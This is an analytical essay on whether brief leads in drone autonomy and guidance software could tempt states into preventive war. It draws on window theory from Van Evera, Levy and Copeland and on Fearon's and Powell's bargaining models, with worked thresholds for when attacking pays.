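# Short-lived advantages in military autonomy and the temptation of preventive attack

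## What a window is, and how military autonomy could open one

In the study of war, a window is a period in which one state's military strength relative to another's is declining or about to decline. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), dates this use of the word to the 1970s and credits it to James Wade, a US Defense Department official. Scholars disagree about how often such periods lead to war. Autonomous weapons are a new case in this debate. They can navigate, home in on a target or even choose one without a human directing them at that moment. Much of their performance depends on software, which can change within weeks.

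Suppose two neighbours, A and B, both claim a border province. Each has a large stock of small attack drones and defends itself mainly by jamming the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots. A has just given its drones software that finds targets even when the link is jammed. B's drones still need the link, but A's intelligence service expects B to have the same ability in three months.

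For those three months A has a window of opportunity, because it can attack with good prospects that it expects to lose later. B has a window of vulnerability during the same months, because its defences have fallen behind and it is open to attack or threats of attack. If B also builds twice as many drones as A, it will overtake A once it has the software, and A's jammers will no longer protect A. A can then expect a window of vulnerability as soon as its window of opportunity closes. Van Evera writes that a single window can be both kinds at once if the declining state expects to fall all the way from dominance to helplessness.

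A power shift, meaning a change in how two states would fare if they fought, is under way between A and B. A is stronger for now but is the declining state, and B is the rising state. Six months earlier, A was the rising state and B was the declining one. If B's spies had learned of A's software before it reached A's units, B would have had a reason to strike before the drones were ready.

Parts of this case already exist. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of its flight. Russia uses AI-enabled drones too.

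### Long and short windows

Van Evera calls a window long-term when it comes from slow trends, such as unequal economic growth or a military build-up. It is short-term when an action, such as mobilising an army, changes the balance quickly. Germany had both kinds of window in 1914. Russia planned to enlarge its forces between 1914 and 1917, so German leaders thought they had about three years left. Germany also mobilised a month faster than Russia that August, but this lead would last only until Russia had finished mobilising.

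Windows can also have internal or external causes. Internal causes are growth, armament and mobilisation within the two states. External causes are diplomatic, as when a state briefly has more allies than usual. A's lead over B is short-term and internal, but an external event could produce a similar lead. If a third country stopped selling processors to B, A would gain months on B even if its own drones had not improved.

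Some power shifts are gradual and can be measured well enough by changes in armies, populations and economies. Jack Levy, another political scientist, contrasts these in *Preventive War* (2011) with sudden steps that come from arms sales or technological breakthroughs. One of his examples is the Trans-Siberian Railway, whose completion Japanese leaders feared in 1904 because it would bring Russian power to East Asia. A software update is also a sudden step, but it is much harder to see than a railway under construction, because A's drones look the same the day after the update as the day before.

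### Windows, first moves and two kinds of early attack

A window gives only one side a reason to attack, because that side does better in a war now while the other does better by waiting. A first-move advantage gives both sides a reason to attack, since whichever strikes first gains by it. On the first day of the 1967 war, for example, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had warned beforehand that an Arab first strike would be fatal.

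A first-move advantage and a window can each exist without the other, as Van Evera points out. Two evenly matched rivals that park their drones in the open near the border have a first-move advantage but no window, because neither is declining. A and B have a window even if it makes no difference who fires first.

An attack that exploits a window is preventive, meaning that a state attacks now to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. An attack is preemptive when a state thinks that its enemy is about to strike and that it would gain by moving first. Levy separates the two by motive. A state that preempts does not want war but sees no choice, while a state that attacks preventively wants war soon because it fears a worse one later.

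Writers on the ethics and law of war tend instead to classify an attack by how soon the threat will arrive, calling it preemptive if the threat is imminent and preventive if it is distant or indefinite. For a slow build-up, the two tests usually agree. The timing test is hard to apply to a threat three months away, which is neither imminent nor distant. Under Levy's test, an attack by A would be preventive however soon B's new drones arrive, because A has no sign that B is preparing to strike.

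### Autonomy, function by function

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) argues that calling a whole weapon autonomous is imprecise. A person may control some functions and not others, and the degree of control may change during a mission. It is more useful to ask which tasks the machine performs alone.

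For a small attack drone, navigation is the first of these tasks. Jamming satellite signals can leave an ordinary drone lost, but a drone with image-matching navigation can compare its camera's picture with stored photographs of the terrain. Russia already uses such a system on several types of small drone, according to Sergey Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president whom Fakti quotes in *Flash* (2026). Ukrainians have also found one, built around a flight controller called Susanin, on the larger Geran-4 and Geran-5. American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched images in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The technology now costs less, so more weapons can carry it.

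Terminal guidance covers the end of the flight. The pilot picks a target, and the drone keeps flying at it even if the link to the pilot breaks. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the maker of the Lupynis sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. It also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, although the strikes remain imprecise.

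Target selection is a larger step because the software picks what to hit. Recognition programs detect familiar classes of vehicles and people reasonably well, but they have more trouble telling a wrecked tank from a working one, or a soldier from a civilian. Lawmakers and diplomats draw their main line at this function. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected, even if the weapon tracks and identifies them by itself. At the United Nations, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained in September 2026 that a system's capabilities matter,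 not the purpose of its design. United Nations records show that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

In August 2026, Steckler wrote that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot. By November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN had cited Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that could search for and choose targets themselves.

Coordination of many vehicles, often called swarming, is the least mature of the four functions. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, the company behind the Lupynis, called the state of swarming "overstated". Ukrainian officials believe that Russia uses AI to plan routes and time successive waves of Geran drones, but this is much less advanced than drones adjusting to one another in flight. If swarming worked, a few operators could launch a very large opening strike. Navigation and terminal guidance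 already matter because they make jamming, the main defence against small drones, less effective.

### How a lead begins and how it ends

A lead can start with a software update. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* asks why Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks when many parts of the US Defense Department struggle to do so with far more time and money. A military can also install an update on drones already in storage, improving the whole stock at once.

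Data takes longer to build up. Recognition software learns from examples, preferably ones gathered where it will operate. The robotaxi company Waymo has recorded more than 500,000 hours of driving on the roads its cars use, and Steckler finds nothing comparable for the battlefield. An army gathers such data every day when it is at war, but in peacetime it may not even use what it already has. In 2024, the manager of a US Army AI programme said that its data was scattered and unlabelled.

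A good drone matters only if it can be built in large numbers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said Ukraine would build over 7 million small first-person-view drones this year (Kakissis 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). At $300 apiece, guidance modules for a tenth of them would cost about $210 million, which is not much for a country at war.

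Soldiers then have to learn to use the new systems. Fielding means giving trained units working systems in useful numbers, and Steckler, drawing on earlier scholarship, argues that it matters more than invention in determining who gains a military advantage. The US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones from 2014 to 2025, but some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat.

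Countermeasures can offset an advantage in military autonomy. Autonomy is itself a countermeasure to jamming, but it also has weaknesses. Russian and Ukrainian troops set out inflatable and plywood decoys, lay smokescreens and wear cloaks that mask body heat. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Fog and darkness can have a similar effect without any effort by the defender.

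Copying is easy when the parts are widely available. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson processors, which Russia buys through grey-market suppliers. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say that AI guidance is cheap, does not depend on critical components and can be transferred from one type of weapon to another.

A rival may be about to field a system from its own programme and have no need to copy the leader's, in which case the leader's secrecy won't delay it. Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose from a few hundred in June 2026 to nearly 3,000 in August, according to Ukrainian figures in VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran*, and a Ukrainian air force commander says Russia is fitting machine vision to the Geran-4.

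A state begins to lose its lead when it uses the technology, because captured weapons speed up both copying and countermeasures. Attack drones come down on enemy ground, some in pieces large enough to study, and Ukrainian military intelligence has already published a description of how Susanin works.

These routes produce advantages that last for different lengths of time. One software update can create a lead and another can cancel it. Mass production and trained crews take much longer to build and for a rival to match, so they are worth more in a war and less likely to make anyone feel they must act now or lose the chance. The leads that could vanish within months are mostly small. The more worrying case is when A already has the drones and crews, and an update then gives it a short-lived lead.

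### When a brief lead could tempt its holder

A transient advantage is a military lead that its holder expects to lose soon. It can tempt a government to attack only if it is large and there is a way to turn it into a lasting gain before the lead disappears.

The size of a window depends on what the lead allows an army to do. Van Evera gives an example in which the ratio of forces between two states flips from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can conquer with less than a 2:1 superiority, the flip opens a large window. If conquest takes 3:1, neither side can overrun the other before or after the flip, so there is no window. Drones that reach their targets five times as often do not make an army five times as strong, because the infantry, artillery and minefields have not changed.

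A lead in software is harder to judge than a lead in tanks. A can count B's drones by satellite, but it cannot measure the quality of B's code. It also cannot be sure how its own drones will cope with B's jammers until it has flown against them. A government may therefore overlook a real lead, or be tempted to attack by an imaginary one that will not help it win. In the 2018 course outline *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls windows common in perception but rare in reality.

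In 1870 France's war minister expected his country's lead to fade, and he favoured war before Prussia improved its rifles and copied the mitrailleuse, an early French machine gun. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), ties the strength of the motive for preventive war to four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how inferior it will end up, how likely a later war is and how likely victory is. In 1952–54 American leaders expected their superiority over the Soviet Union to give way to parity, not inferiority, and Van Evera counts this among the reasons why they took more risks but did not start a war. Levy adds that a shift that looks permanent gives a stronger motive than one that looks temporary. This weakens the case for attack in a software race, because a state that expects to regain the lead with its next update loses rather little by waiting.

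Conversion is probably the hardest of the four. According to Military Strategy Magazine, preventive war is alluring because a state hopes to damage its rival's forces so badly that the rival no longer poses a threat. Levy warns that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. A drone force looks like a poor target by that standard, because its workshops are small and its code survives in backup copies. Faster targeting does not guarantee strategic success either. American forces used AI to speed up targeting and hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their war with Iran, but Steckler sees no strategic success in it. Seizing land is a better prospect. A could take the disputed province and fortify it, and if defence is easier than attack, A might hold the province after its lead has gone. But it would have to mobilise, advance and dig in within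 three months, while B's engineers studied the wreckage from the first day.

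## The argument that closing windows cause war

A government can expect a war to be terrible and still prefer it to waiting. A's leaders may be choosing between fighting B this spring, with drones that B cannot jam, and facing a better-armed B in the summer. Levy calls this reasoning "better now than later". In 1987 he treated the preventive motive as one of several causes of war, linking a change in power to a decision to attack. By 2011 he could think of no war that this motive had been enough to cause by itself.

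The leaders of a declining state fear that they will lose leverage, that their rival will keep raising its demands and that war will come anyway, on worse terms. The dispute itself matters less to them than the balance of power. A might go to war over a province it hardly wants if the fighting would set back B's drone force by years.

Levy gives two reasons why a fast decline may be more dangerous than a slow one. Leaders do not know how far their rival will rise, so they judge by how fast it is rising. A fast decline also leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Neither reason fits software very well. B may copy one feature of A's drones in three months and then get no further, and A can rearm as quickly as B can. But A's leaders may still conclude from B's speed that it will rise much further.

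Even a limited power shift can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important threshold. Levy's clearest example is the nuclear threshold, which Israel tried to keep Iraq from crossing when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A state that relies on jamming to stop drones might see a rival's jam-proof guidance as a similar threshold. The comparison is weak because guidance software, unlike a nuclear weapon that keeps its value for decades, loses much of its value once the defender finds decoys or smoke that defeat it.

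Dale Copeland presents a narrower theory in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He tries to explain wars that threaten the whole system of great powers, such as the two World Wars, and he expects a dominant state in decline to start them. He assumes that its leaders are rational, want security and cannot be sure what their rivals will want later. He argues that they are most likely to attack if they think the decline will be deep and they cannot stop it.

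To judge this, Copeland separates military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning resources such as population and raw materials that a state could later turn into strength. A state that leads in arms but has a smaller economy than its rival has good reason to think that its lead, once lost, will not return. When there are several great powers, a declining state needs a large military lead before it will risk a major war, but when there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker.

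By Copeland's standard, a three-month lead in guidance software is a poor reason for a major war, because the decline that follows is shallow and, if A's programmers are as good as B's, not inevitable. The lead becomes more dangerous if A is falling behind in everything else. Suppose B's electronics industry is growing twice as fast as A's, and A's generals expect B to outbuild them by a wide margin within five years. The software lead is then a brief advantage during a long decline, and perhaps A's last. Trade could have a similar effect. In his later work, according to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland argues that leaders see access to vital foreign markets and raw materials as a matter of security. If A's supplier of processors cut it off, a temporary lag might start to look permanent.

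### Attacking now, or only risking war

Van Evera lists seven ways in which windows make war more likely. He tests them by checking whether leaders in Japan, Germany and the United States acted and argued as he predicts during periods between 1933 and 1954. He does not test whether wars are more common when windows are larger, because that would take far more data. His evidence therefore shows more about how leaders think when they see a window than about how often windows lead to war.

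The most direct effect of a closing window is preventive war. But if B will only catch up with A, not overtake it, A has no reason to fear permanent decline and little to escape by fighting.

A short window can still matter when leaders expect each day of waiting to make a war deadlier. As Arab armies gathered on Israel's borders in 1967, Israeli officers estimated that every day of delay would add 200 casualties if war came. But Israel had already mobilised, and its leaders thought war was close. A brief lead in drones could similarly influence a government whose troops are already at the border, but a government at peace would use up much of the lead preparing for war.

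In the second effect, which Van Evera calls bellicose diplomacy, leaders accept a greater chance of war because an unwanted war would be less disastrous now than later. A window too small to make a government choose war can still make it run this risk. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany's window was too small to justify choosing war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking such a war to crush Serbia.

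Some of Bethmann Hollweg's contemporaries also argued that a crisis would be a "touchstone" of Russia's intentions. They reasoned that if Russia fought now, it would have fought later anyway, and Germany would do better to find out early. A could use the same argument to justify occupying a single border village and waiting to see how B responds. The reasoning is faulty because B might fight for its village without ever having planned to attack A. But the argument does not depend on a deep decline, so it could easily arise in a contest where leads are small and short.

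### Why the rising state's wish to wait does not keep the peace

B has a strong incentive to avoid war until its new drones are ready. Copeland points out that a rising state can get what it wants more easily by waiting, even if it wants status as well as security. Levy supports this with psychology experiments in which people tended not to gamble with a nearly certain gain but would gamble to avoid a loss. Both argue against A. F. K. Organski, who expected the rising challenger to start the war.

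A can start a war alone, even if B wants to wait as much as A wants to fight. B can keep the peace only by offering A something better than fighting. The next four effects Van Evera describes all make such an offer harder to find or to believe.

B could promise to leave the province alone for good, but A knows it will not be able to hold B to this once B is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Even if B is sincere, it may fail to convince A. In Van Evera's view, states reach agreements easily in this situation only if the agreements also freeze the balance of power, and diplomats seldom control the forces changing it. A freeze on drone software would be especially hard to verify.

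Some rising states do not want a deal yet. In 1969 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, rejected an American peace plan partly because he did not want to negotiate from an inferior position.

The commitment problem is smaller when the lead is smaller. If B will be only slightly stronger in the summer, breaking its promise would still mean a hard war, so A can mostly rely on the promise and loses little by accepting it.

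A window also makes both sides expect war, which adds to any other reason they have to attack. Russian leaders knew in 1914 that Germany was considering a war before Russia had finished its arms programme, and this was one reason they hurried to mobilise. A rising state that would rather wait can therefore end up moving first. This could happen even if A's lead lasts only a few weeks, as long as B expects A to attack in that time. If B keeps its drones in a few depots near the border, its generals may want to launch them before A can destroy them.

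However, B's leaders may not feel this danger. Van Evera cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that governments habitually underestimate how threatening they look to others. If B does not realize that its next update frightens A, it will not expect the update to provoke an attack. This misperception makes war less likely, although misperception usually has the opposite effect.

Rising states also have a motive to hide what they want. In 1933, when France could still have crushed Germany's small army, Hitler declared that his great task was to secure peace in the world. Diplomats cannot settle a grievance they do not know about, or correct a false belief behind it. If a rising state hides its aims, other states may form an alliance too late to deter it.

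When leads are short, a state that is behind has less reason to hide its grievances and more reason to hide its capabilities. B has publicly claimed the province for years and cannot drop the claim for just three months, but it can hide the date of its next update. Van Evera discusses hidden capabilities mainly in connection with first-move advantages, but B would have the same motive as Hitler in 1933, which was to get through a weak period without provoking an attack. Secrecy could make war less likely if B hides its work well, because A will feel no hurry if it doesn't know its lead is ending. It could also make war more likely, because if A learns only that B is hiding something, it may imagine a greater threat than there is.

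The argument about hurried diplomacy probably applies best to short leads, because hurry depends more on how soon a lead will end than on how far the state will then fall. In the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, most American policymakers found the case for an air strike compelling. They did not work out the idea of a naval quarantine until 19 October, and President Kennedy's advisers did not see until the 26th that a pledge not to invade Cuba could resolve the crisis, as it then did. Van Evera thinks that the United States might have used force if it had been in more of a hurry. It was in more of a hurry in September 1950, when American troops had just routed the North Korean army. Within twelve days of their landing at Inchon, President Truman decided to send them across the border, before China could convey a clear warning.

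Three months is long compared with these crises, but A must decide early enough to use its lead before it ends. If it would take ten weeks to move the troops, seize the province and dig in, A's government has about three weeks to decide, and B has the same three weeks to make an offer. With a six-week lead, A could not finish in time unless its forces were already in place. Very short leads may therefore pass before anyone can act on them, except between armies that are already facing each other.

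The seventh effect begins after the balance has shifted. States that have gained power demand land, influence or status to match it, and those that have lost power refuse because they fear that one concession will lead to further demands. Before the First World War, for example, many Germans argued that their country's growth entitled it to a larger empire. Such claims build up over years. A few weeks of better drone software are unlikely to convince even A's own citizens that they deserve more territory, and the lead would end before A could make a formal demand.

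### When a window does little harm

Van Evera allows that a window matters less between states with few conflicts of interest, because the declining state has less reason to expect a later war. This does not apply to A and B, which claim the same province. But most pairs of states have no such dispute, so a lead in drones gives neither a reason to attack.

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller observes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and he attributes the difference to type of government. He argues that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever started one. Levy considers this too strong, and Van Evera counts Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as preventive. New allies can also make up for a decline, and Schweller lists declining states that looked for them instead of fighting.

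Levy doubts that great powers will trust allies with their long-term security, because alliances are unstable and depend on each country's domestic politics. These weaknesses matter less when the danger lasts only a few months. Negotiating a treaty may take longer than that, but a friendly state that already has a working countermeasure could ship it within days.

A declining state can also catch up by building up its own strength. Levy expected this to work better over the long term than the short, because he had in mind reviving a country's industry. A state can improve guidance software much faster than it can revive a steel industry. If A can write its next update in three months, it will soon regain its lead without a war. How fast A declines then matters less than how fast it can recover. A state that buys its software abroad, or has run out of ideas for improving it, has more reason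 to fear the same decline.

Windows can even help keep the peace. A rising state may delay war until the dispute fades, and a declining one may settle while it still has leverage. In the 1950s, two expert panels advised President Eisenhower to reach a settlement with the Soviet Union while the United States still had nuclear superiority. Van Evera believes that windows have led to dangerous policies far more often. However, he takes most of his examples from wars and crises, and historians have less to write about when a window closes without one.

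### Leads that change hands

Most of this argument is about decline in one direction, but in a software race the lead may go back and forth. For example, state A might lead from January to March and state B from April to June, with A expecting to lead again from July. Copeland treats such oscillations in power as a different form of decline from that caused by a weaker economy. Oscillations support two opposite conclusions about the risk of war.

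A has less to lose by waiting, since it has only three bad months to get through. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, and Levy regards this as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement. Promises also become somewhat more credible. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that cooperation is easier when future dealings matter more to both sides, and Van Evera adds that windows weaken cooperation by making later retaliation less effective. Unlike a state in permanent decline, A will regain its power to retaliate, so if B breaks an agreement in May, A can punish it in July.

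The other conclusion is that each side has to fear the rival's next turn in the lead. In June, when B's lead is about to end, B will have the same motive to attack that A has in March. A can foresee this in March and may attack before B's lead begins. Van Evera describes this danger and quotes the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that anyone without a guarantee of peace would want to start a war "at the moment that suits his own interest". Fear of B's attack is enough to give A a reason to attack first, even if A does not expect a permanent decline.

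Which conclusion holds depends mainly on how much damage one side can do during a single turn in the lead. A can wait if B could only raid some depots and take a few villages, but if B could overrun A's capital by June, the better drones that A expects in July would come too late. To wait, A's leaders must also trust their engineers' forecast. B's new drones may already be flying in tests when A's next update is only a plan, and a cautious government will give more weight to B's drones than to its own plan.

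Even a weak temptation to attack can add up to a large risk if it recurs often. If the lead changed hands every three months, with a 2 percent chance of an attack before each change, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 55 percent. The risk at each change might fall over time, though, as each side saw the other pass up opportunities to attack.

Both sides may also believe at the same moment that they are declining, because governments can misjudge the trend or measure power in different ways. On these grounds, Levy disagrees with Van Evera, who treats the motive for preventive war as one-sided. In 1870, France's war minister wanted an early war, and so did Prussia's army chief, who wanted to fight before France's military reforms took effect. With autonomous weapons, A may measure power by guidance software and see B catching up, while B measures it by the number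 of drones and sees A building new factories. Neither side then wants to wait, so neither is in a position to offer the other a deal from patience.

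## The bargaining model and when a brief lead makes attack pay

Leaders of a declining state weigh how much power they expect it to lose against the damage a war would do. Political scientists formalize this trade-off with a bargaining model, which treats war as a destructive way to divide something that two states could have divided by agreement. The model shows roughly how large a state's lead must be, and how quickly a war must end, before that state does better by attacking.

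### Why there is nearly always a deal to be had

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the model with two players who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average. Both players do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would waste $40 that the players could otherwise share.

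Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war for the province, and a war would cost each of them a tenth of the province's value. A should then accept any share above 40 percent, and B should let A have any share below 60 percent. The shares between these limits are called the bargaining range.

If A's new guidance software raises its chance of winning to 70 percent, the bargaining range moves up to between 60 and 80 percent but stays just as wide. B should concede more of the province, and A should accept the concession instead of fighting. A lead in drones changes the terms of the deal, but both sides still have a reason to make one. Fearon thinks it is not enough to explain a war by showing that a state expected to gain more than it lost, because both sides could have done better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting.

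The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a deal exists even if they cannot divide the prize. Two evenly matched states could toss a coin for the province and avoid the losses of a war, but the loser of the toss could refuse to hand the province over.

A deal can also fail because each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not. If both players in the $100 game are sure they will win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can give both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and the other knows it. Before the war of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not have corrected them, because Russia would not have believed a mere announcement,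 and fully explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced Japan's chance of winning.

State A could prove its lead in drone software by flying its new drones through state B's jamming in front of foreign observers, but B's engineers would immediately start work on a counter. If A keeps its lead secret, B will refuse terms it would have accepted had it known about the lead, and A may decide to fight for those terms. A loses less by revealing its lead if B will catch up within weeks anyway.

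### Why B's promise is not enough

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states fail to agree because of the commitment problem, even though they understand each other's forces and aims perfectly and so have no secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both the commitment problem and secrecy to a race to build superintelligent AI.

To see how large a power shift has to be, divide time into years and count the whole province as worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Four numbers then matter:

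- p1 is A's chance of winning a war that starts now, while it has its lead.
- p2 is A's chance of winning once the lead has gone, and it stays the same from then on.
- d is the discount factor, which is what A would give today for 1 next year.
- k is the cost of a war to A, spread over all later years and measured as a share of the province.

If A attacks now, it can expect p1 − k a year forever. An income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − d) today, so the war is worth (p1 − k)/(1 − d) to A.

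If A waits, the most that B can give it this year is the whole province, which is worth 1. Next year B will be stronger and will offer A only just enough to keep it from fighting. A war at that point would bring A p2 − k a year, so A gets p2 − k a year in peace as well. Seen from today, those later years are worth d(p2 − k)/(1 − d). A does better to attack if

(p1 − k)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 − k)/(1 − d).

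Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting terms gives the condition for attack:

p1 − d·p2 > (1 − d)(1 + k).

Fearon writes this with the rising state's chances and a single lump-sum cost, but it is the same inequality.

If d is 0.9, k is 0.1 and p2 is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.11, and attacking is the better choice when p1 is above 0.56. At exactly 0.56, war and peace are both worth 4.6. The value of peace is made up of 1 for the first year and 3.6 for all later years.

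This threshold is low. A will attack over a loss of just over six percentage points, even if B offers it the entire province for a year, because one good year does not make up for worse terms in every later year. Doubling the cost of war, k, to 0.2 raises the threshold only to 0.57, because B knows that A then has more to lose by fighting and reduces its later offers accordingly.

A's leaders can reach this conclusion without expecting B ever to attack them. Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia too, but its hold on the oil supply would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

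A also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a smaller share, B would gain nothing by growing stronger, and A would have no reason to attack now. But B knows that next year A will prefer a smaller share to a war.

### Putting a two-month lead into the model

The model treats a war as a single lottery with odds fixed on the day the war starts, but a temporary advantage may run out before the war ends. One simple way to allow for this is to average the lead over the length of the war, though this is an illustration, not a published result.

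Suppose the software adds 0.2 to A's even chance of winning, but only for two months. If the war ends within those two months, A gets the full benefit and p1 is 0.7. If it lasts four months, A has the lead for half of it and p1 is 0.6. For any war of at least two months, the lead adds 0.4 divided by the length of the war in months. This exceeds the necessary 0.06 only if the war ends within about 6.7 months.

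Many wars last longer. Powell cites 78 wars between 1816 and 1985 that lasted about 15 months on average, although a few very long ones raise the average. In a 15-month war, A's lead would add less than 0.03 to its chances of winning. A would therefore need a plan for a short war, but it could not keep the war short by itself, because B would have good reason to give up ground to gain time until its own drones were ready.

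Averaging may understate the lead's value if the first weeks determine how the rest of the war goes. If the drones help A's infantry reach the mountain passes in May, B will have to attack uphill in August, even though the lead is gone by then. Averaging may also overstate the lead's value, because troops who advance too far while the lead lasts are exposed once it ends.

Whether A attacks also depends on who sets the terms of the peace. In Fearon's model the rising state, B, sets them, so B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's version the declining state, A, makes the offers and keeps those savings even after its lead has gone, so peace is worth more to A. In that case, if a war would destroy a tenth of the province's value, A attacks only when its chance of winning now is above about 0.66.

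The length of the periods also matters, because B can offer A only what the province yields before the balance shifts. With one-year periods, A benefits from B's first offer for a whole year. If B can reopen the deal as soon as A's two-month advantage ends, the offer is worth much less. The table applies the same averaging to each combination.

| Who sets the terms | How long B's first offer lasts | A attacks if its chance of winning now is above | Longest war that still tempts A |
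|---|---|---|---|
| B | one year | 0.56 | 6.7 months |
| B | two months | 0.51 | 38 months |
| A | one year | 0.66 | 2.5 months |
| A | two months | 0.62 | 3.3 months |

The 38-month limit, which implies that A would risk a three-year war to exploit a lead of only two months, rests on two assumptions. The first is that B dictates the terms forever, even though the two states are by then evenly matched. The second is that A never regains the lead. Evenly matched states would more probably share the savings from peace, which would put the limit somewhere between 3.3 and 38 months. The model is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating a single limit.

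Powell's general rule is that states fight when the shift in power during one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. When the declining state sets the terms and both sides are very patient, it takes a shift of at least 11 percentage points to cause a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 50 points to cause one that would destroy a third. Under these terms, unlike under Fearon's, the prospect of a more destructive war does help keep the peace.

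First-move advantages fit the same rule, because if A does not strike today, B can strike tomorrow, which amounts to a sudden shift of power towards B. No deal is stable if the states are patient, a tenth of the prize is at risk, and A's chance of winning is over 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when B does. Fearon doubts that such an advantage has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that the advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes other problems harder to solve.

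Both models assume that a war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting can end a commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. If A takes the province in June and B fields its new drones in August, B can demand the province back. The attack is then worth less than the model implies, and A needs a larger lead to justify it. The objection is weaker if A can fortify what it takes.

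### Governments that fight for their own sake

Powell also drops the assumption that a state is a single actor. In this version of the model, a government shares the country's income with an opposition faction, and winning a war improves the government's chance of staying in power. The government may then prefer a large share of the income left after a war to a small share of the full income available in peace.

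Suppose that A's government has an even chance of keeping office in peacetime, the faction out of power gets a fifth of the income, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If A has an even chance of winning, no deal will satisfy its government if victory would raise its chance of staying in office above about 69 percent. If new drones raise A's chance of winning to 70 percent, that threshold falls to about 63 percent. A lead too small to tempt the country as a whole could therefore tempt a government that expects to lose the next election.

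### Buying time until the lead has passed

In the basic model, B can offer A only the province itself, but it could also offer money. If A's chance of winning is 0.7 now and 0.5 later, war is worth 6 years of the province's income to A and the best peace is worth 4.6, so B would have to pay another 1.4 years' income to prevent an attack. If the war would last five months, A's chance of winning averages 0.58, and the gap falls to 0.2 years' income, or about ten weeks' worth. B can therefore buy A off cheaply when A's lead is close to the threshold.

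B may not yet have the money to pay A, because most of its gains lie in the future. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, mention a model by Krainin and colleagues in which access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem. If B could borrow against its future income, it could pay A while A still has its lead. But a lender would have to believe that B will survive to repay the loan.

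Land is riskier to concede because it can be a source of military strength. If B gives up a mountain pass, it may no longer be able to defend the valley behind it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the states never fight as long as they can transfer land in slices too small to change the balance much. Powell finds that a river or ridge prevents this peaceful outcome only if taking it changes the odds of winning considerably, by about 11 percentage points if a war would destroy a tenth of the prize.

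A rising state could also give up part of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. B could delay its update, or even give A a copy, but A's engineers could study the copy to learn how to fool B's drones.

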